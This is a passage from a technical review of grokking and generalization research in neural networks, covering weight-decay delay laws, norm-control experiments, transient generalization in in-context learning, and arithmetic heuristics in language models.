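- Reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 raised the average time to generalization from 2,100 steps to 12,700.
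- Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91.
- On sparse parity, the norm was larger at the end of training than at memorization, and the networks generalized without any delay. The law allows a delay only if the norm has to fall.

The predicted delays match the measurements less well in detail. Reducing the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make the delay about 20 times longer, but the time to generalization became about 120 times longer. When the modulus increased from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. Multiplication modulo 97 took 3.5 times as long as addition, although the logarithm of its norm ratio was only about a fifth larger. Weight decay and learning rate clearly affect the pace, but the norm ratio does not explain all the differences.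 The time a network needs to build the general circuit may explain some of the rest.

No network generalized with very weak decay (0.01) or very strong decay (5). The runs with weak decay lasted 15,000 steps, but the law would predict a wait of around 100,000 if the norm had to fall as far as in the other runs, so they were too short to distinguish slow generalization from none. With strong decay, the weights stayed too small for memorization.

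Manir and Rupa also describe a narrow range of useful decay strengths. Among their four-layer networks with one common activation function, none of the five trained with a decay of 0.002 generalized, while all five trained with a decay of 0.0005 did. But the networks with weaker decay were also twice as wide and had three times the learning rate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of decay.

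Kim (2026) reached a similar law in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* by analyzing models whose output is linear in their weights, trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the share carried over. A typical β of 0.9 makes the delay ten times shorter than it would be without momentum, unless the optimizer applies weight decay separately from the momentum calculation.

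The slow part of the improvement comes from weight changes that alter the network's answers to other inputs but not to the training examples. The training loss doesn't affect these changes, so only weight decay can drive them. In Kim's test on modular addition, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The theory does not explain grokking without weight decay, or how a network forms new features.

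### Holding the norm fixed

The delay law describes how long the norm takes to fall, but it does not show that the norm has to fall for grokking to occur. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by controlling the norm directly. The two Truong studies come from the same group, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The main experiment used a two-layer network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Without intervention, the norm rose while the network memorized, then fell under weight decay. The network generalized when the norm reached about 54.6. This value varied by only 1 to 2% across training sets covering 30% to 65% of the table, which made it look like a threshold.

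The researchers then let networks memorize the training sums. Before the networks generalized, the researchers began multiplying all the weights by a single factor after every step, chosen to hold the norm at 0.85, 1, 1.15 or 1.3 times its usual value at generalization. Each condition had 16 runs, and networks with different target norms started from identical weights and data. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% accuracy on new sums.

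| Norm relative to its usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm, so the usual value is not a threshold that they have to reach. But the norm had a large effect on the timing. In a finer series of ten levels, the delay followed

T ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

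where ρ is the norm divided by its usual value. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ slightly more than doubled the wait. The formula held up to a ρ of about 1.25, beyond which the wait grew more slowly.

This result also shows that a short experiment can be misleading. The group had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, because no network at the highest norm and a learning rate of 0.001 generalized within 20,000 steps. Most of the networks generalized when given 30,000 steps, and in a repeat with 160,000 steps, all 12 runs did.

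Control experiments support the conclusion that the norm itself caused the delay. Networks held at their usual norm generalized about as fast as networks left alone, so the rescaling did not cause the delay. Changing the norm once and then letting it vary freely had little effect, because training soon moved it back.

Larger weights may also lengthen the wait by making updates of the same size matter less, but this effect seems too small to explain most of the increase. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.3 times its usual value made the wait 19 times as long but reduced the relative size of an update by only about a third. Even an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

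The effect of a low norm is harder to separate from that of ordinary regularization, because networks held below their usual norm generalized about as fast as networks that reached similar norms through stronger weight decay. A norm can also be too low, as with modulus 31, where networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorized the training sums but did not generalize in the time allowed. For the four larger moduli in the same test, from 41 to 71, the delay grew at nearly the same exponential rate.

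The experiment is strong evidence that generalization does not require the norm to fall to a particular value, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that networks generalize because the general solution needs less weight. Rescaling almost cancels weight decay, since decay also shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor. But a network with a fixed norm still has to use its weights efficiently. Under cross-entropy loss, once the network answers every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further only by getting larger logits from the same norm. According to the theory of circuit efficiency, this favors the general circuit even when the total norm cannot fall.

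### Layer normalization

Many networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size. If all the weights just before this step double, the rescaling cancels the change almost entirely, so the size of those weights has little effect on the function the network computes.

In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm at generalization varied by 15 to 17% when they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the final weights, which turn the network's internal activity into logits, varied by only 3 to 5%. No normalization follows these weights, so their size still determines how large the logits are. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

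When the researchers removed layer normalization, the total norm again had a strong effect. The median wait rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times. The wait still grew exponentially with the norm, but at a faster rate than in the two-layer network.

The total weight norm is a poor measure of complexity in normalized networks because much of it can change without affecting the output. A falling norm in such a network does not by itself show that the network has found a simpler function.

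The result also depends on the task. On sparse parity without layer normalization, holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay. Truong and colleagues suggest that parity has general solutions at many different norms, while modular addition has essentially one that works best at a particular norm, but they did not test this.

### Other penalties

Penalties other than weight decay can also lead to grokking. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with either an L1 penalty, which favors solutions with few nonzero weights, or a nuclear norm penalty, which favors weight matrices of low rank. Networks grokked with either penalty, and a weaker penalty or a lower learning rate delayed generalization, as with weight decay. With the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm of the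 weights rose even as the networks generalized.

They also proved that, for a broad class of penalties, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength, provided that the penalty favors the general solution. A delay that scales this way is therefore evidence that some penalty is slowly changing the solution, but it doesn't show that the penalty is on the weight norm.

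Different penalties can lead to different rules. Suppose the two-weight model has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 2. Of the weights that fit it perfectly, weight decay favors (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest sum of squares, and an L1 penalty favors (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. If the rule is to return the second number, only the L1 penalty selects it. In Musat's addition example, weight decay selects the rule, but an L1 penalty does not favor (1, 1) over (0, 2), because the absolute values of both add up to 2.

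Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues showed the same difference on a larger scale. A model had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. With a small L1 penalty, it first matched the sums with the wrong list and found the right one much later. With weight decay alone, its error on the hidden list dropped abruptly as the weights shrank, but it never found the right list. So a sudden late improvement does not prove that a model has learned the rule.

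In this task, the model's design could replace the penalty. When the researchers represented each number as a product of two or more weights and started the weights small, gradient descent recovered the list without an explicit penalty. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the others, so numbers that are already larger grow faster and the rest stay near zero.

These experiments support the idea that a preference for simplicity can lead a network to learn a rule, but they don't suggest that weight norm has a special role. The network has to prefer the kind of simplicity the rule has, and that preference can come from the architecture as well as from a penalty.

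### Grokking without weight decay

The division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. One explanation is that networks can move from a lazy regime, in which they fit the training data while their internal features hardly change, to a rich regime, in which they learn features suited to the task. The lazy regime usually follows from large initial weights. According to Boursier and colleagues, the transition can happen in classification without weight decay, but without it, the transition tends to come later and less sharply. On this account, weight decay speeds up feature learning, and compression need not be what causes that learning.

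Weight decay might also help for reasons of numerical precision. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that networks without regularization keep enlarging their logits after they have memorized the data, until the computer can no longer represent the remaining error. With 97 possible answers, for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 22. That data point then has almost no influence on training.

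Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding problem, and networks grokked without regularization. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping logits small enough for learning to continue. Some networks trained without it may fail to generalize because of the limits of computer arithmetic, rather than because they lack a preference for simple solutions.

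In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (October 2026) calculated the grokking delay in a model trained without weight decay. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one weak feature that always indicates the label, and many noise features unrelated to it. The model multiplies the weak feature by two weights, u and v, and each noise feature by a single weight.

One experiment used 400 examples and 360 noise features, with the informative feature at a hundredth of the typical size of a noise feature. By chance, a combination of the noise features matches most of the training labels, and the model finds it quickly. But 360 features cannot fit 400 random labels exactly, so about a tenth of the squared error remains. This error slowly strengthens the informative feature, which gradually replaces the noise. The time this takes is proportional to

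1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

where ε is the size of the informative feature, d the number of noise features and n the number of examples. Here it comes to 500 units of training time, multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting weights and the target accuracy. If the informative feature were ten times as strong, it would be 50.

The weight norm rises while this model generalizes. The model's formulas give the early solution, which is based on noise, a squared norm of about 9. To use the weak feature fully, u and v must both reach 10, for a squared norm of 200. Weight decay therefore makes the rule harder to learn, and at a strength above about 0.00017, it prevents the model from ever reaching 95% accuracy on new examples.

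This is clear evidence that delayed generalization does not require a falling norm or a preference for small weights. The remaining training error is enough, although training accuracy does not reveal it. The result is limited to a simple model that is given the informative feature and has fewer noise features than examples. When there are more noise features than examples, they can fit every label and leave no error to strengthen the informative feature. Accuracy on new examples then stays at chance, and weight decay only shrinks the weights that the rule depends on.

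## Why further training can replace a general solution with memorization

In grokking, a network memorizes first and finds the general solution later. Some networks do the reverse, which researchers call transient generalization. They first learn a method that works on any task of a certain kind, then specialize in their training tasks and lose the ability to handle new ones. Networks also lose a general rule in ungrokking, but that happens after researchers remove training examples, while transient generalization happens with longer training on data from the same source.

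The best-studied cases involve in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

### Regression from examples in the input

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used a problem that Allan Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task is a list of eight numbers, t. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the answer y is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by the matching number in t, plus some noise. The network reads 16 pairs of x and y from one task and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

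The researchers drew M tasks at random and trained only on those, but every training sequence contained new inputs. The network could therefore benefit from memorizing the tasks but not from memorizing the sequences. Two methods suit this problem:

- Ridge regression estimates t from the pairs alone, with a slight pull toward zero. It works for any task.
- The memorizing method compares the pairs with all M stored tasks and averages those tasks, giving the most weight to the ones that fit best.

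A smaller example shows how the memorizing method and ridge regression differ. Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and 2, and the noise has a variance of 0.125, as in the experiment. If the true task is 2 and the network is given one pair, x = 1 and y = 2, the memorizing method estimates 1.98 and ridge regression estimates 1.78. If the true task is a new one, 1.6, and the network is given ten pairs with x = 1 and y = 1.6, ridge regression estimates 1.58, but the memorizing method estimates 2.00 because 2 is the closest training task.

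The general solution therefore always has a higher loss on the training tasks than the memorizing method, whereas in the usual grokking experiments both solutions can fit the training data. This higher loss explains why training would end in memorization, but it is harder to explain why a network would learn ridge regression at all.

Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. The fully trained networks behaved like the memorizing method when trained on up to 128 tasks, and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended somewhere in between.

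Transient generalization appeared below this threshold. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing method. Performance on new tasks peaked at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The model's test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

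### The local learning coefficient

To explain the switch, Carroll and colleagues used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how precisely training has to set the weights to keep the loss low.

The LLC, λ, measures how quickly the region of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. When ε is small, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the region has a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first region 100 times narrower but the second only 10 times narrower. A weight that does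 not affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

For a well-behaved statistical model, the LLC is half the number of parameters. For a large neural network it can be much lower, because it accounts for weights that have little or no effect.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrives. Suppose one solution is simpler and another more accurate. After n examples, their relative probability is approximately

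ln(P_simple / P_accurate) ≈ Δλ · ln n − Δℓ · n

where Δλ is how much lower the simpler solution's LLC is, and Δℓ is how much higher its average loss is. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which matter most when n is small.

If the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, the simpler solution is more probable up to about n = 19,800.

| Examples | Advantage from simplicity (20 ln n) | Disadvantage from loss (0.01n) | Favored solution |
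|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | Simpler |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | Simpler |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 230 | 1,000 | More accurate |

Halving the difference in loss slightly more than doubles the crossover, to about 42,600 examples. The calculation resembles Marty and colleagues' comparison of description lengths, except that here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data instead of staying fixed.

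When the losses are equal, the formula favors the simpler solution for every n above 1, so it explains why grokking can end in a general solution but not why memorization comes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms could in principle account for such a transition.

### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Applying the formula to ordinary training requires a further assumption. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which applies the formula to aligned and misaligned solutions, hypothesizes that training finds the weights that Bayesian inference would favor and that more training steps correspond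 to a larger n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its link to ordinary training as conjectural.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides some mathematical support. It studies gradient descent with a very small learning rate and random noise that is equally strong in all directions. Once the loss reaches zero, the noise keeps moving the weights among the perfect fits, and the analysis suggests that the weights drift toward fits with a lower LLC.

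Suppose the loss is w₁⁴ · w₂². It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect fits form two crossing lines. The LLC is 1/2 on the line where w₂ is zero, except at the crossing, and 1/4 on the other line. If training starts on the first line, noise should move the weights along it until they reach the crossing, after which they should stay on the second line. Weight decay causes a similar drift in grokking, but here noise alone is enough.

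The result covers only solutions with equal loss, so it supports the hypothesized preference for a low LLC but not the hypothesized trade-off between the LLC and the loss. Larsson also does not prove that training converges to the proposed behavior, and the noise in real training is not equally strong in all directions. ReLU networks would need a separate theory, because their loss is not smooth enough.

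### Complexity in the regression networks

Carroll and colleagues used the formula to predict how the outcome depends on the number of tasks. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so training should go straight to it. With more tasks, the memorizing solution's LLC should exceed that of ridge regression while its loss remains lower, so training should approach ridge regression first and switch to memorization later. With many tasks, the difference in loss becomes small and the difference in LLC becomes large, so the switch should come very late.

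They estimated the LLC of each trained network by letting noisy training move its weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As predicted, the LLC of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression around the number of tasks where transient generalization began.

The increase stopped above 32 tasks, which surprised the researchers. They suggest the networks may have memorized only approximately. The explanation for the threshold depends on a solution that memorizes several hundred tasks having a high LLC, but the researchers could not measure this because no network in the experiment memorized that many.

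Measurements during training gave weaker support. Among the networks that showed transient generalization, some of those trained on fewer tasks had a sharp rise in LLC around the time they performed best on new tasks, which would fit a switch to a more complex solution. In those trained on more tasks, the rise was weak or absent. The LLC of all the networks also fell late in training, which may have hidden the switch.

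The threshold itself is a problem for the theory. If the memorizing solution has even a slightly lower loss, the formula says that it must win eventually, however many tasks there are. Yet networks with 362 or more tasks kept the general solution until training ended. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations:

- The networks may lack the capacity to memorize so many tasks accurately. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which fits this idea. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit, since 362 tasks consist of only 2,896 numbers, but a network also has to compare its input with all of them.
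- Training may have been too short. But with 362 tasks, performance on new tasks was best at step 28,300, long before training ended.
- The networks may lose their ability to change. In a similar network, many internal weights had collapsed toward zero at a comparable stage.
- Gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian formula here.

The researchers do not choose among these. Their experiment is good evidence that a network can lose a general solution without weight decay, and more tentative evidence that the LLC determines when this happens.

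### Predicting the switch with three fitted numbers

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. They trained transformers on three families of tasks. In the first, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. The second is linear regression, as above. In the third, the network sees noisy items with labels, then labels one of them again.

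For each family, the researchers wrote down two ideal predictors. The memorizing one assumes that the current task is one of the D training tasks, and the general one assumes only that it comes from the same distribution as those tasks. The researchers then modeled the network's output as a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 1 / (1 + e^−η) on the memorizing predictor, where

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

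N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much higher the general predictor's loss is than the memorizing predictor's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight.

The researchers fitted the three free parameters, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs under some combinations of training time and task diversity, then tested the model under others. Across 72 sets of conditions with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the model explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on regression. It agreed with 92% of their classifications, and its rank correlation with their predictions on the urn task was 0.97.

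The formula also predicts when memorization overtakes the general solution:

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch by making the memorizing predictor more complex and by making the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL. The exponent amplifies both effects. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the wait. In the urn experiments, the time to memorization grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although in the last two measured cases it was even longer than predicted.

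On this account, the diversity threshold may only be the number of tasks above which memorization takes longer to replace the general solution than the experiment lasts. Wurgaft and colleagues found that urn networks trained on many tasks were still moving slowly toward memorization. The predicted wait grows without limit as ΔL approaches zero, so with enough tasks a network could keep the general solution however long it trains.

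Wider networks memorized more readily. The model fits this with a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty on complexity. A larger network may therefore be less likely to keep a general solution when a more complex one fits the training data better.

The accurate predictions are strong evidence that these networks behave like a mixture of two predictors whose balance shifts smoothly with training time and task diversity. They are weaker evidence that complexity causes the shift, because anything else that slows memorization as tasks are added could produce similar curves. The researchers also tested the model only on tasks from training, and acknowledge that compressed program length is a crude estimate of a solution's complexity for a transformer.

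### The learning-speed explanation

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) offer an explanation that does not require a penalty on complexity. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, they argue that the general and memorizing circuits develop at different speeds, and that the faster one removes the errors the other would have learned from.

One study trained a one-layer transformer on K items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every input contained 100 labeled items followed by one of them without its label. The network could find the earlier copy of that item in the input and copy its label, which also works for new items, or it could recall the label from its weights. Networks memorized the labels when K was well below about 10,000 and learned to copy when K was well above that.

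One explanation comes from a simplified model in which an attention head copies labels, a separate feedforward part stores them, and the model adds their outputs. The copying circuit improves very slowly at first, at a rate that depends on how much error the stored labels leave. If the feedforward part memorizes everything first, no error remains and the copying circuit never forms.

The copying circuit takes the same time regardless of the number of items, K, but memorization takes longer as K increases, growing roughly as K^0.7 in separate experiments. The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal. The feedforward part could fully memorize the datasets on both sides of this threshold, so a lack of capacity does not explain the threshold.

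The time needed to learn copying also grows in direct proportion to the number of items in the input. The threshold should therefore grow as the input length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the input length makes the threshold about 2.7 times as high. The theory also predicted that small differences in the starting weights would decide the outcome near the threshold. With K at 9,666, some networks learned to copy early in training, others never did, and few fell in between.

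In this account, generalization is transient because memorization continues slowly after the copying circuit has formed. As the network relies more on stored labels, the copying circuit does less to reduce the loss, and weight decay gradually removes it. The circuit disappeared only when the researchers applied stronger decay to the attention head than to the feedforward part. In the simplified model, the circuit survives if weight decay is not applied to its output strength.

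Carroll and colleagues saw networks lose the general solution without any weight decay. The difference probably comes from the problems the networks were trained on. Copying a label always gives the right answer, so memorization can't improve on a network that copies perfectly. In the regression problem, memorizing the training tasks lowers the loss below what the general solution can reach, so minimizing the loss can be enough to make the network switch to memorization.

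### Two thresholds in one network

A later study, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), found evidence for both speed and capacity. It trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains. In a Markov chain, a fixed table gives the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. The general solution counts which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The memorizing solution identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and uses its stored table.

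The first threshold was at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains memorized without ever forming the general circuit that counts pairs of symbols, while those trained on more formed this circuit and later replaced it with memorization. To test whether learning speed sets this threshold, the researchers weakened the updates to one part of the general circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold without changing the architecture or the network's computations. In another test, they gave the network the identity of the chain, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

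The first test, slowing the updates, is more informative. Telling the network which chain it is seeing also makes the memorizing solution simpler, so a trade-off between loss and complexity would predict the same change. Slowing the updates affects neither the loss nor the complexity of a finished solution, so a purely Bayesian account would predict no change in the threshold.

The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains, above which the researchers expect networks to keep the general solution indefinitely. They estimated it from how long the general solution lasted at smaller numbers of chains. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so halving the distance to the threshold makes the solution last about four times as long. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorized, gave about 5,000. Both are extrapolations, because no experiment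 can show that a network would never memorize.

Capacity seems to set this second limit. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, the number of chains at which memorization stopped being useful grew almost exponentially, up to a point, with the size of the internal code that identifies the chain. Removing one layer from the part that turns this code into predictions lowered the limit by a factor of ten. Identifying the chain was comparatively easy, but the main difficulty was retrieving the right probabilities for so many chains.

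### Diversity beyond the number of tasks

These accounts mostly measure diversity by the number of training tasks, which can be misleading. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of the space of possible tasks the training set covered. Each task was a direction on a sphere, and all the training tasks lay within a certain angle of one pole. Networks handled tasks near the opposite pole once this angle reached about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of dimensions.

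In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They analyzed the regression problem using kernel machines, which compare inputs with a fixed measure of similarity and so cannot develop new features or circuits. As the data grows, these models first learn the average training task, then something close to the general solution, and finally corrections that pull their estimates toward the training tasks.

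The corrections depend on irregularities in the particular set of tasks. The tasks come from a normal distribution, which is fully described by its mean and covariance, but a small sample also has accidental higher-order patterns, such as skewness and unusually heavy or light tails. A model that has learned only the mean and covariance treats new tasks much like old ones. It starts to memorize when it also learns the higher-order patterns. Adding tasks helps because it weakens these patterns.

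Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers by keeping the number of tasks at 256 and changing the tasks' fourth-order statistics, which describe the tails of their distribution. With an ordinary random set of tasks, the networks approached the general solution and then memorized. Reducing the fourth-order pattern to 30% of its usual strength delayed memorization, and with the pattern removed, the networks kept the general solution throughout training.

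The number of bits needed to store the tasks does not easily explain this, since each set contained 256 tasks of the same size. An explanation based on the LLC remains possible, because the LLC depends on the data as well as the network. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they leave its extension to language and other nonlinear problems to future work.

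### Separating complexity from speed

The effects of complexity and learning speed are hard to separate because adding tasks usually makes a memorizing solution both more complex and slower to learn. The slowed-circuit experiment separated them at the first threshold, where speed clearly mattered. It did not test whether speed also determines when a network that has already generalized switches to memorization.

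Researchers could test this by starting training from a network that has already memorized several hundred regression tasks. If the Bayesian trade-off applies to training and still favors the simpler solution at that point, the network should move to the general solution for a while. If only learning speed matters, the network should keep memorizing, because the general circuit would have little error left to learn from. Researchers could also use this network to measure the LLC that the trade-off explanation requires, which Carroll and colleagues could not obtain.

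Another test would compare two sets of tasks whose memorizing solutions have the same loss and LLC but take different amounts of time to learn. The trade-off predicts the same switching point for both sets, while the learning-speed explanation predicts a later switch for the slower set. Much longer training on many tasks would help distinguish both explanations from a capacity limit, which would prevent full memorization no matter how long training lasts.

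## Whether language models learn rules or collections of heuristics

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small networks that train on the same examples or tasks many times. Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text, and they usually train on a given passage only about once.

In one-pass training, every batch of text is new to the network, so the loss measures compression. As in prequential coding, the loss summed over the whole run is a description length for the text and the network together. A network that learns a reusable pattern early has a shorter total description length, whether its weight norm grows or shrinks.

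### Weight decay in language-model pretraining

Developers also use weight decay in this kind of training, but it seems to have a different effect there. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-2 language model (124 million weights) on web text. Even without weight decay, the model predicted new text about as well as its training text, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay still slightly lowered the final training loss.

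Their explanation is that an update of a given size matters more when the weights are small. If the norm of the weights is half as large, the update changes their direction twice as much, so weight decay, which shrinks the weights, acts like a higher learning rate. They tested this by training a model without weight decay and adjusting its learning rate at every step to compensate. Its loss matched that of the model with weight decay throughout training. But this worked only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits of a number's fraction instead of 23, the model without weight decay diverged.

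The two models' loss curves match, so there is no measured benefit that a preference for small weights could explain, at least in a model of this size. The models may still have learned different circuits.

D'Angelo and colleagues also question the role of the weight norm in image networks trained for many passes over the data. Some of their networks finished training with the same weight norm and training loss but made different numbers of errors on new images, depending on the earlier learning rate. They conjecture that noise from large updates favors networks whose output is less sensitive to changes in the weights. Jacot's complexity measure also includes this kind of sensitivity.

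Weight decay matters more when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With standard settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, models overfitted if they were too large or saw the text too often, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With tuned settings, the loss on new text fell steadily as models grew.

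Averaging several models helped even more. Together, three separately trained models of 300 million weights had a lower loss than the researchers projected for a single model of unlimited size. Large groups also worked best when their members were trained with less weight decay than a single model needs. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. If that is right, the tendency to rely on one sufficient feature, which also produces shortcuts, reduces accuracy even on ordinary text.

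*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking parts of the input helps even with strong weight decay. These studies mainly measure how well models predict more text of the same kind, so they show that weight decay can limit overfitting but not that it leads models to learn rules.

### How much a model can memorize

Limited capacity may also create compression pressure. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, distinguish the information a model holds about its particular training data from what it holds about the process that generated the data. When there was nothing general to learn, models similar to GPT stored about 3.6 bits per weight. As the datasets grew, models memorized until they reached capacity, then began to generalize and memorized less. The researchers call this change grokking, although it comes with more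 data rather than longer training on the same data.

The estimate helps explain the results on repeated text. The lowest loss that Kim and colleagues projected for a single model corresponds to about 4.9 bits per token, so memorizing the part of 200 million tokens that such a model cannot predict would take roughly 990 million bits. A model with 275 million weights could store that much. The 1.4-billion-weight model had about five times the necessary capacity, and the smallest had about half. This rough calculation fits the finding that larger models needed stronger weight decay.

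In one-pass training, capacity is much tighter. The GPT-2 model of D'Angelo and colleagues could store about 450 million bits and trained on around 3.3 billion tokens. With about 0.14 bits of capacity per token, it had to discard almost everything specific to individual passages.

A full model does not have to learn rules, though. There are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and a table of their answers takes about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, that is less than 0.02% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights. The table would easily fit, although it would take up room that the model could use for other text. Many partial patterns, each right for some of the sums, would also fit.

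### Heuristics in arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic with patterns of this kind. They studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to give the answer as a single token, without first writing out any reasoning. Most of the analysis concerns Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and is small by the standards of late 2026.

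The researchers first located the components that affect the answer by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measuring how the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, and feedforward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. In each of these 16 layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep most of the performance.

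They then classified the neurons by comparing the prompts that activated each one most strongly with the prompts that met a simple condition, such as the first number being even, the answer lying in a certain range or the answer leaving a certain remainder. If the overlap was more than 60%, the neuron counted as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

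No single heuristic identifies the answer. One neuron in Llama 3 8B raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range, as it does for 226 − 68. If other neurons raise the scores of answers that end in 8, then both heuristics raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178. Of these, a third heuristic for answers between 140 and 165 would raise only the score of 158, the correct answer.

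Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these neurons:

- Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts it applied to. It did less damage on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.
- Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a particular prompt did much more damage than removing the same number of important neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

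Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because it combines many independent patterns in no particular order. It is neither a lookup table nor a step-by-step algorithm. The prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

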